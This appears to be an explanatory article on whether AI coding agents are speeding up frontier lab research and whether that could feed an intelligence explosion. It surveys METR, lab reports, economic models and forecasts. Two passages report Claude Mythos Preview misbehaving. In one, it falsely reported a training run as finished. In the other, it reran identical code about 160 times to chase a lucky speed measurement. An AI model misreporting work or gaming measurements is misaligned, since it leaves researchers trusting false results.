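McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace. The company's chief science officer published a chart of pretraining progress in December, which covers part of that subject.

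### Google DeepMind's steadier index

Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own pace, and found no significant acceleration of research in its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The lab's internal capabilities index had recently risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before:

0.118 / 0.091 ≈ 1.3.

A rise of 30 percent could be meaningful, as it equals the lower figure that METR said would not surprise it for Anthropic. But a lab releases only a few major models a year, so one unusually good model can change the slope by 30 percent. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and a greater effort by the organisation rather than to AI.

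Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with speeding up Gemini's development. Google had by then released four new versions of Gemini in a few months. Mint also reports that Alphabet will spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and other projects in 2026. With that much new money, Google's models might have improved faster even if its researchers had never used an agent.

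Kavukcuoglu's remark and the safety report can both be accurate. If older sources of progress have become harder to exploit, for example because new ideas are harder to find, AI agents may have made up for the loss. AI would then be a major reason a lab improves at its present rate, even if it hasn't raised that rate much. An index can't show this, because it measures only the combined result.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

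OpenAI distinguishes the inputs to research, such as agents and compute, from its outputs, which are improvements in the models. Its agents' success rates measure the research process, so they can't show by themselves that models are improving faster. OpenAI's best public evidence on outputs is the record of pretraining loss it published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026.

Like the bits-per-byte score in Karpathy's experiments, loss is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. OpenAI's test text is its own code. Under a standard scaling law, loss falls as compute grows, but by less and less:

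L = E + k × C^(−α),

where C is the compute used for training, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and k and α are constants. Suppose that the removable part is 0.50 and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by a fifth. It then falls to 0.40, to 0.32 and to about 0.26, so the successive gains are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06. A lab that increases its compute at a constant rate should therefore see its progress on this measure slow down.

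By contrast, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. This is the most striking sign of acceleration from any of the three labs, and a change that large is unlikely to be noise.

The figure of seven isn't comparable with METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, because the first is based on loss and the second on a capabilities index, and nobody knows exactly how one converts into the other. The AECI also reflects post-training, which produced a growing share of the improvement in 2025. If OpenAI gave pretraining less attention that year and then returned to it, the loss could have dropped sharply while overall progress changed much less.

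If a test consists of one company's code, a model that trains on more code, or on code in a similar style, will predict the test better without improving equally at everything else. OpenAI's agents now write much of the code its staff use, and later models may predict such code more easily.

There is also little evidence that AI caused the fall. OpenAI's pretraining researchers did not credit Codex with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although agents may have helped by running more experiments. More compute, better data or one good human idea could also have contributed. OpenAI said the larger effect could conceivably come later, with AI bringing an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

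### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given success rate. To calculate it, METR collects tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and gives them to the model. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time the person took.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how the original version combined three sets of tasks, because no single set suited both GPT-2 and recent models. The easiest set had 66 short steps from software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest had problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

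If a model succeeds at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 50 percent of two-hour tasks, its 80 percent horizon is half an hour and its 50 percent horizon is two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, which may be only five minutes for a two-hour task.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised task set, estimated that recent growth was about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. At the recent rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

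This earlier acceleration began before coding agents did much of the labs' research, so AI assistance can hardly explain most of it. *METR Time Horizons* links it to the growth of reinforcement learning, and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and could no longer expand so quickly. A lab can evidently double its pace for a while by finding a new way to use compute, so a speedup alone doesn't show that AI is accelerating research.

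### Naam's case against the graphs

By early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of four hours on METR's tasks. Some forecasters have used capabilities indexes to extend the trend. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used the AECI to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Ramez Naam compared such projections with what OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their agents' real work. He calculated 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous requests or broken tools. Horizons estimated from capabilities indexes were roughly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, or 41 times Google's.

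Part of the gap comes from METR's human times, which are for generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR counts as five hours could take an OpenAI researcher half an hour. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3.

Much of the rest of the surprise comes from requiring 80 percent success. In October OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50 percent horizon was probably around two hours. In real work, agents fail some short tasks for unusual reasons, such as a missing permission or an unclear request. These failures lower the 80 percent horizon even when the agents can do much longer tasks of other kinds.

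A fixed gap would also matter less than it seems, because the horizon grows exponentially. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at 3.6 months each, or about three years at seven months each. Benchmarks would then be a few years ahead of real work but would still measure the pace of progress correctly.

Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening. He found that from June to October, the 80 percent horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than predicted by METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress. If so, benchmarks may exaggerate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

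The measured horizon could also lag behind the agents' ability if researchers had begun to delegate harder tasks of the same length, and four months is a short period. But METR says the doubling it found applies to well-specified tasks, and Naam gives a good reason not to extend it to ordinary research.

However, agents can speed up a lab even if they can't complete long tasks. A researcher who hands over twenty 15-minute jobs a day saves several hours if the results are easy to check. Naam's figures are mainly evidence against predictions that agents will soon do research without people, and weaker evidence about how much agents already help the researchers who direct them.

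### Why the labs' results may differ

Anthropic's models may be improving faster than Google's. Anthropic also started further behind, which makes a large ratio easier to achieve. The apparent disagreement depends partly on which of METR's estimates is compared with Google's. METR's estimate of a 1.9 acceleration at Anthropic is well above Google DeepMind's 1.3, but its estimate for models from all developers, 1.4, is almost the same.

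The two assessments also addressed different questions. METR first measured whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, then estimated how much of the speedup was due to AI. Google DeepMind considered whether research had accelerated significantly. If Google had hired an outside evaluator who credited AI with 80 percent of its 30 percent increase, the headline from the same data might have been that AI had made progress about a quarter faster.

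A trend for the whole industry can differ from the trend at every company in it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows this with revenue, a rough measure of how useful customers find the models. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Anthropic's share of the total was increasing, which would raise the combined growth rate even if neither company's growth sped up.

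Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Similarly, an index that follows the best model from any developer can start rising faster when a faster-improving lab takes the lead, even if no lab has sped up.

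Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. METR's data included models that Anthropic finished training in September and October, while an index made up mostly of older models would not show any recent change. Research results also take months to make it into a finished model. OpenAI began using agents heavily around June 2026, so models released in early autumn could have benefited from only a short period of that use.

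## Why does a lab speed up less than its researchers do?

Anthropic's staff thought AI had made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's pace had only doubled. Both figures could be right, because a 12-fold gain on part of the work produces a much smaller gain on the whole.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it:

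S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k),

where p is the share of the original time spent on that part, k is how many times faster the part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole.

If AI makes 55 percent of a lab's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the result is

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0.

If AI instantly did the work that now takes 55 percent of a lab's time, the lab would move only 1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2 times as fast, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. The 55 percent is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real share.

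After the 12-fold gain, the unassisted work takes up 91 percent of the remaining time. Doubling the speed of AI's part again would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.0 to 2.1, but extending the 12-fold gain to another tenth of the work would raise it to 2.5. For this reason, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which doesn't fit Anthropic's figures very well. Kwa points out that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, there would be a limit to how much faster coding could increase the amount of code. An engineer who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her output of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so either coding used to take at least seven eighths of their time, or they now write more code for each hour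 of other work. The second explanation is more plausible. For example, a team might build three versions of a tool and compare them instead of meeting to decide which one to build.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this kind of trade-off. The model has an elasticity between research tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, and AI able to do 55 percent of the tasks, the most that unlimited AI labour could achieve is

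0.45^(−1/(1 − 0.61)) ≈ 7.7

times the original output, instead of 2.2. But this is too optimistic for a real lab, because the model deliberately leaves out the compute that experiments need.

### When compute is the scarce input

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it can take the form

Y = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

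where Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is labour (including the agents' work), and a is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible will use about σ percent more compute per worker.

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

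Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L).

If labour and compute both start at 1 and compute stays there, quadrupling labour raises output to 1.6, and unlimited labour raises it to at most 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute as the half that doesn't speed up.

A higher elasticity changes the result dramatically:

| Elasticity | Labour × 4 | Labour × 12 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
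| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 30 | No limit |

With four times as much labour, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 give fairly similar outputs, so a lab can't learn much from its experience so far about what would happen with 100 times as much. The limit also rises steeply with the elasticity, from about 5 at 0.7 to 512 at 0.9.

Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute could stop an acceleration driven by software alone. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, and pointed to manufacturing, where economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and machines of about 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson replies that labour can probably replace compute in AI research more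 easily than it can replace machines in a factory.

Agents also need compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The share was probably tiny at first, but if it keeps growing, a lab will have to choose between running more agents and running more of the experiments they propose.

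### Can lab data settle the question?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how labs had spent their money. If compute can easily replace people, a lab should buy far more of it per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They collected estimates of wages, headcount, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 data points, one for each company and year.

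Their first model measures compute by the number of calculations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute compute for labour and vice versa. At that value, when the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, compute per employee rises about 380-fold.

The second model counts only experiments close to the size of the largest models. If training runs also grew 380-fold, each employee had far more compute but could run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not replace it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

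The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption determines the number of large experiments a lab can run, which is one of the two inputs in the second model. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over the years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

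Which model fits depends on whether researchers need larger experiments as AI advances. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small runs.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, but less so if a lab varied AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

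OpenAI's poll on what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents came close to asking this. If output follows the formula with an elasticity of 1, losing 30 percent of the compute is as bad as losing 40 percent of the headcount when compute has a weight of 0.59 and labour 0.41:

0.7^0.59 ≈ 0.6^0.41 ≈ 0.81.

The agents would then raise output by a factor of 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.2, compared with 1.7 if output depended only on headcount, so including compute removes most of the gain. But we can't tell from the poll whether an elasticity of 1 is correct.

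### Did Mythos make Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff reported that they were, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic published this figure in the model's system card, the technical report released with it, and estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, partly because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, which takes compute. To double the pace of progress this way, staff would need to be roughly 40 times as productive as they would be without AI, about ten times the reported figure.

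Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He objected that "four times as productive" could mean several things:

- Faster staff: AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, but without AI.
- More staff: AI is as useful as having four times as many similar employees, again without AI.
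- Higher output on chosen tasks: without AI, the work that employees did last week would have taken four times as long.

Faster staff are worth much more than extra staff. People who work four times as fast can finish a ten-week project in two and a half weeks, but a team four times as large has to divide up the work, and some steps can't start until others have finished. The third meaning is even weaker evidence of progress, because people choose different tasks when they have AI.

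Greenblatt then estimated what a fourfold gain of the first kind would do. He assumes that progress in research methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so the gain would speed up that progress by 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15. But he attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better methods, and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The overall result is

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.8.

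He considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would give a result between 1.3 and 2.1. One outside guess supports the lower end. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Gemini researcher who thought the programme might be five times as fast with ten times the compute. That implies an exponent of about 0.7 for compute and leaves 0.3 for labour, although the researcher may also have been thinking of compute for larger training runs.

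On Greenblatt's main assumptions, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic's figure of roughly 40 is so much higher that the company probably used a different definition of uplift or a different model of research. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, Anthropic's figure implies that a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

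He thought it very unlikely that Mythos had made the staff four times as fast. His low-confidence guess was that it had made them 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. By his formula, a staff speedup of 1.55 would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was much higher, but it covered the autumn, when the staff had stronger models.

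Anthropic's own checks also support some scepticism. In the first weeks of using Mythos, employees claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

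### Extra work of lower value

Imagine a researcher who can run ten experiments a month by hand and chooses the ten most promising. With agents she runs 40. If each further batch of ten is worth half as much as the one before, the total value is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 ≈ 1.9

times the original. She could truthfully say that her month's work would have taken four months without AI, but she would never have done most of it by hand.

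Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they remembered that developers in METR's earlier trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

Time saved on individual tasks can be misleading even when it isn't exaggerated. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and compared this with the time people actually spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. This measure is of the third kind in Greenblatt's list, and it covers only the tasks for which people used Claude Code.

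In an earlier survey, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work its staff did with Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done. When it later polled 130 research staff, it tried to exclude such tasks by asking only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That leaves out many side projects, but researchers may still run more experiments than a project needs.

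Some of the additional work is valuable. A small experiment that looked unpromising may succeed, and a tool that nobody previously had time to build may help a whole team.

### Checking and waiting

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it, which is already a problem at Anthropic. If a team makes ten code changes a day and each takes half an hour to review, reviewing takes five hours a day. With eight times as many changes, it takes 40 hours, so the team needs five people reviewing full time or has to review less carefully.

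The Mythos system card gives an example of how slow checking can be. An employee asked the model for a tutorial on making code run faster on a different type of chip, and it produced a long document with interactive figures. The employee found four factual errors. When asked to check everything again, the model found four more bugs, including a function it had invented. The model also mistook a training run's target for the amount completed and reported that the run had finished, so a researcher who believed it might have drawn conclusions from a half-trained model.

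Labs also have to wait for training runs, the largest of which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a lab spends four months preparing a model and three months training it, making the preparation four times as fast cuts the total from seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75 times. In practice, a lab can prepare the next model while the current one is training, but it may have to wait for the finished run to learn some of what it needs. It can also improve an existing model through further post-training, or find more efficient methods that shorten the run. It is unclear how much these approaches can reduce the delay.

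### Can agents save compute?

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better labour gets more research out of the same compute. Agents can design experiments that need fewer runs, find bugs before a run starts and stop a failing run early. If bugs waste 30 percent of a lab's experimental compute and agents prevent two thirds of that waste, the useful share rises from 70 to 90 percent, which is like having 29 percent more chips. Such savings are limited to the compute a lab currently wastes.

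Labs could save much more compute by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model uses a fixed number for how much smaller an experiment can be and still predict a full-scale result. If a run a thousandth of the size is enough, a lab can test 1,000 ideas with the compute for one full-scale experiment. But if agents learned to make equally good predictions from runs a tenth of that size, the lab could test ten times as many ideas on the same chips, and labour would have replaced compute after all. Davidson thinks there is a good chance that compute won't seriously slow a software-driven acceleration until its late stages.

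The labs' pay offers give this reply some support, because they suggest that good judgement can substitute for compute. In Epoch AI's example, a very good researcher would need 15 experiments to learn what an exceptional one learns from 10, so hiring the exceptional researcher is worth the same as having 50 percent more compute.

Agents have so far added much more speed than judgement. An agent that chooses experiments no better than its users do will mostly make them use up their available compute sooner. A reader of Kwa's note described a similar limit in product development, where teams can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Agents can also waste compute. When one Anthropic employee asked Mythos to make some code run faster, it finished the work and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement.

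## Could the speed-up feed on itself?

If AI agents speed up a lab's research, the lab also gets better agents sooner, and those could speed it up again. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

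Cunningham and colleagues point out that the word "unquestionably" goes too far. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, but every new design takes twice as much work as the last. Progress would slow even though machines did all the research. Good's argument depends on whether machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

### When does each doubling come sooner?

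Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold with an example. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the AI's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months, so progress slows. If it takes three papers, the pair needs a month and a half, so progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

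Economists use a more general formula:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ shows how well parallel work adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.6 they make only about 1.5 times as much, because they duplicate some work and have to wait for one another. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 percent if research effort stays the same.

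With human researchers, R grows only as fast as the lab can hire. If AI does all the research, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much of it, so R grows in proportion to A. The formula then becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β),

with a different constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. Researchers often express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research, with a threshold of 1.

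Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.86, each takes 2^0.26 ≈ 1.20 times as long.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.86 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 28 days | 36 days |
| 3rd | 26 days | 43 days |
| 4th | 24 days | 52 days |
| 5th | 23 days | 62 days |
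| 10th | 16 days | 152 days |

Five doublings, which make the AI 32 times as efficient, take 131 days in the accelerating case and 222 days in the slowing one. Ten doublings take about seven months in the accelerating case and just over two years in the slowing one. Progress in the slowing case is still very fast at first, so a ratio below 1 wouldn't rule out a year of dramatic progress.

In the accelerating case, the formula predicts infinite efficiency after 448 days. That can't happen, so the formula must stop being accurate before then.

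The model also makes a strong assumption about compute. It holds the number of chips constant and assumes that research needs them only to run more AI researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* likewise keeps compute for experiments constant and makes AI labour proportional to the quality of the software. If experiments are a bottleneck, as the previous section discussed, research effort will grow more slowly than A. For example, if R grew only with the square root of A, λ would have to be more than twice β for progress to accelerate, and both cases in the table would slow down. In practice labs keep buying chips, which makes research effort grow faster.

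### Estimates of the returns to research

No lab yet does research without people, so economists estimate r from past data. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, r was 1.5.

Forethought gathered estimates of r for several kinds of software, most of them made by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought's own rough estimate for algorithms in general was about 4. Forethought then guessed that r for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, because the estimates mostly left out post-training and entirely new abilities. It lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, since past researchers had more compute every year. The final range includes values above and below the threshold, and both adjustments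 are matters of judgement.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimated r at about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold, while the range for vision, 0.73 to 2.09, includes it. Ho and Whitfill considered this suggestive evidence of increasing returns, but warned that the data were weak and the models probably wrong in important ways. For example, they measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which misses researchers at labs that have stopped publishing.

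Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They averaged the results from three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and started from a doubling time of 4.5 months. If r stayed at this level and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

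A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since the standard model doesn't allow λ above 1. It means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. With the same ratio but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold increase would take about three years instead of one and a half.

However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current models. Frontier labs employ thousands. Even if duplicated work wasted much of this extra labour, the rest could cause a large jump in pace before the feedback loop had any effect.

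These estimates treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could have replaced Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI can do with the same chips) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do). A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI labour sits idle until people finish the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

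Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure comes from two similar growth rates, about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and 2.4-fold for the labs' staff, so a small error in either could put it below 1. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, but he says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

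The capability figure has more room for error. It is based on METR's time horizons and on the assumption that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Ramez Naam's finding that agents have improved more slowly on real work suggests that the figure is too high. But capability would become the obstacle only if horizons grew less than a third as fast as Tadepalli assumed.

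Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain the acceleration while people still do part of the work. They calculated that each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents came out, the gain has been around 9 percent per point. If the index rises by 10 points a year, AI would have to multiply research productivity by about 4 each year, but the actual figure has been about 2.4.

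The 9 percent is a rough estimate based partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so the true figure may be further below the threshold. But the effect has been growing, and METR (2026) says in a research note about the paper that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

These estimates support a ratio near 1 but can't establish whether it is above or below 1. More historical data of the same kind probably won't help much, because the main uncertainty is whether the past is a good guide to a lab with a fixed supply of chips and no human researchers.

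### Why sceptics doubt a runaway

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the objections to an intelligence explosion into several kinds, including bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement and doubts about growth. It cites the philosopher David Thorstad among those who think arguments for an explosion rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth.

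The history of other fields gives good reason to doubt that the speed-up will feed on itself. Chip making, farming and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI researchers have also already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated web pages from the training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on.

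But a field can face steep diminishing returns and still have a high ratio. According to an earlier report that Forethought cites, the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research. On these numbers, chips would easily pass the threshold, but better chips couldn't do the research needed to design their successors. The comparison is imperfect because the spending included equipment as well as labour, and Forethought thinks the figure may be too high.

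A more serious problem for the estimates is that software and compute improved together. For example, researchers with a fixed number of chips might never have discovered how valuable the transformer was, because it helps most in large training runs. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from buying chips, in which case r would be lower if researchers stopped getting more of them.

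Agents may also be speeding up mainly the kinds of work where the possible improvements run out. Kernels are among the things agents improve best, but a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't be made more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents' uneven abilities to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up while agents exhaust one kind of improvement and then slows until they can help with another.

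An acceleration could also be limited to certain fields. Agents can practise AI research, mathematics and coding by trying something and checking the result automatically, while biology often requires slow physical experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. A lab might therefore find better algorithms faster and faster while its models improved much more slowly at work that is hard to check.

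Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, identifies a different problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The growth formula treats improvement as continuous, but a lab has to finish a model before it can use that model for research. Ord calls the time needed for one trip around the loop the "generation time". In the accelerating case above, the formula reaches infinity after 448 days. If every generation took at least 30 days, the lab could complete only 14 generations by then, and 14 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Reaching infinity in a finite time would require generation times to shrink toward zero.

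Ord thinks this is unlikely, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI replaces people, settle at a much faster but steady rate, and eventually level off. Forethought replies that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A lab with a 30-fold gain could train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain for a more powerful model. That could shorten the time between model generations for a while, though it doesn't remove every delay.

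Few people on either side expect infinite progress, so Ord's result mostly changes what an explosion would look like. An explosion could still be dangerous. Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Anthropic also says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. It says the exponential trends it has measured could turn out to be S-curves, perhaps because more compute and data can't produce good research judgement. It considers this unlikely because none of them has bent so far. But an S-curve looks exponential until it bends, so the lack of a bend is only weak evidence that the trends will continue.

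### How the forecasts compare with events

The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI assistants make a fictional lab's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. AI then takes over the research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

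So far, the real speed-up hasn't been very different from the scenario's. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI made the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast in October 2026. If better methods account for two thirds of progress, as Ryan Greenblatt assumes, methods were improving about twice as fast as they would have without AI. That lies between the scenario's two figures. But according to Naam, agents have fallen behind the scenario on real tasks. The scenario's boldest prediction, the very rapid acceleration during 2027, hasn't been tested yet.

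At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues released a new forecasting model that put fully automated coding several years later than the scenario had. In the spring of 2026, Todd reported that with Kokotajlo's preferred settings, this model put the takeoff about two years after the point when AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast. Todd thought labs had just reached that point, which would mean a takeoff around spring 2028. METR's October estimate of the speed-up was already much higher than 1.2, though it came from a different method and later AI models.

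Todd extrapolated that something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion would arrive in three to four years, around 2029 to 2030, if existing trends continued, or in one to two years if progress was accelerating. The signs he suggested watching included whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete six-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and whether the next major models would also be above the trend. Mythos Preview's horizon at that success rate turned out to be four hours. METR's later analysis of Anthropic's unreleased models pointed to a lasting acceleration, which supports the shorter forecast, but the lower estimate for all developers makes the case less clear.

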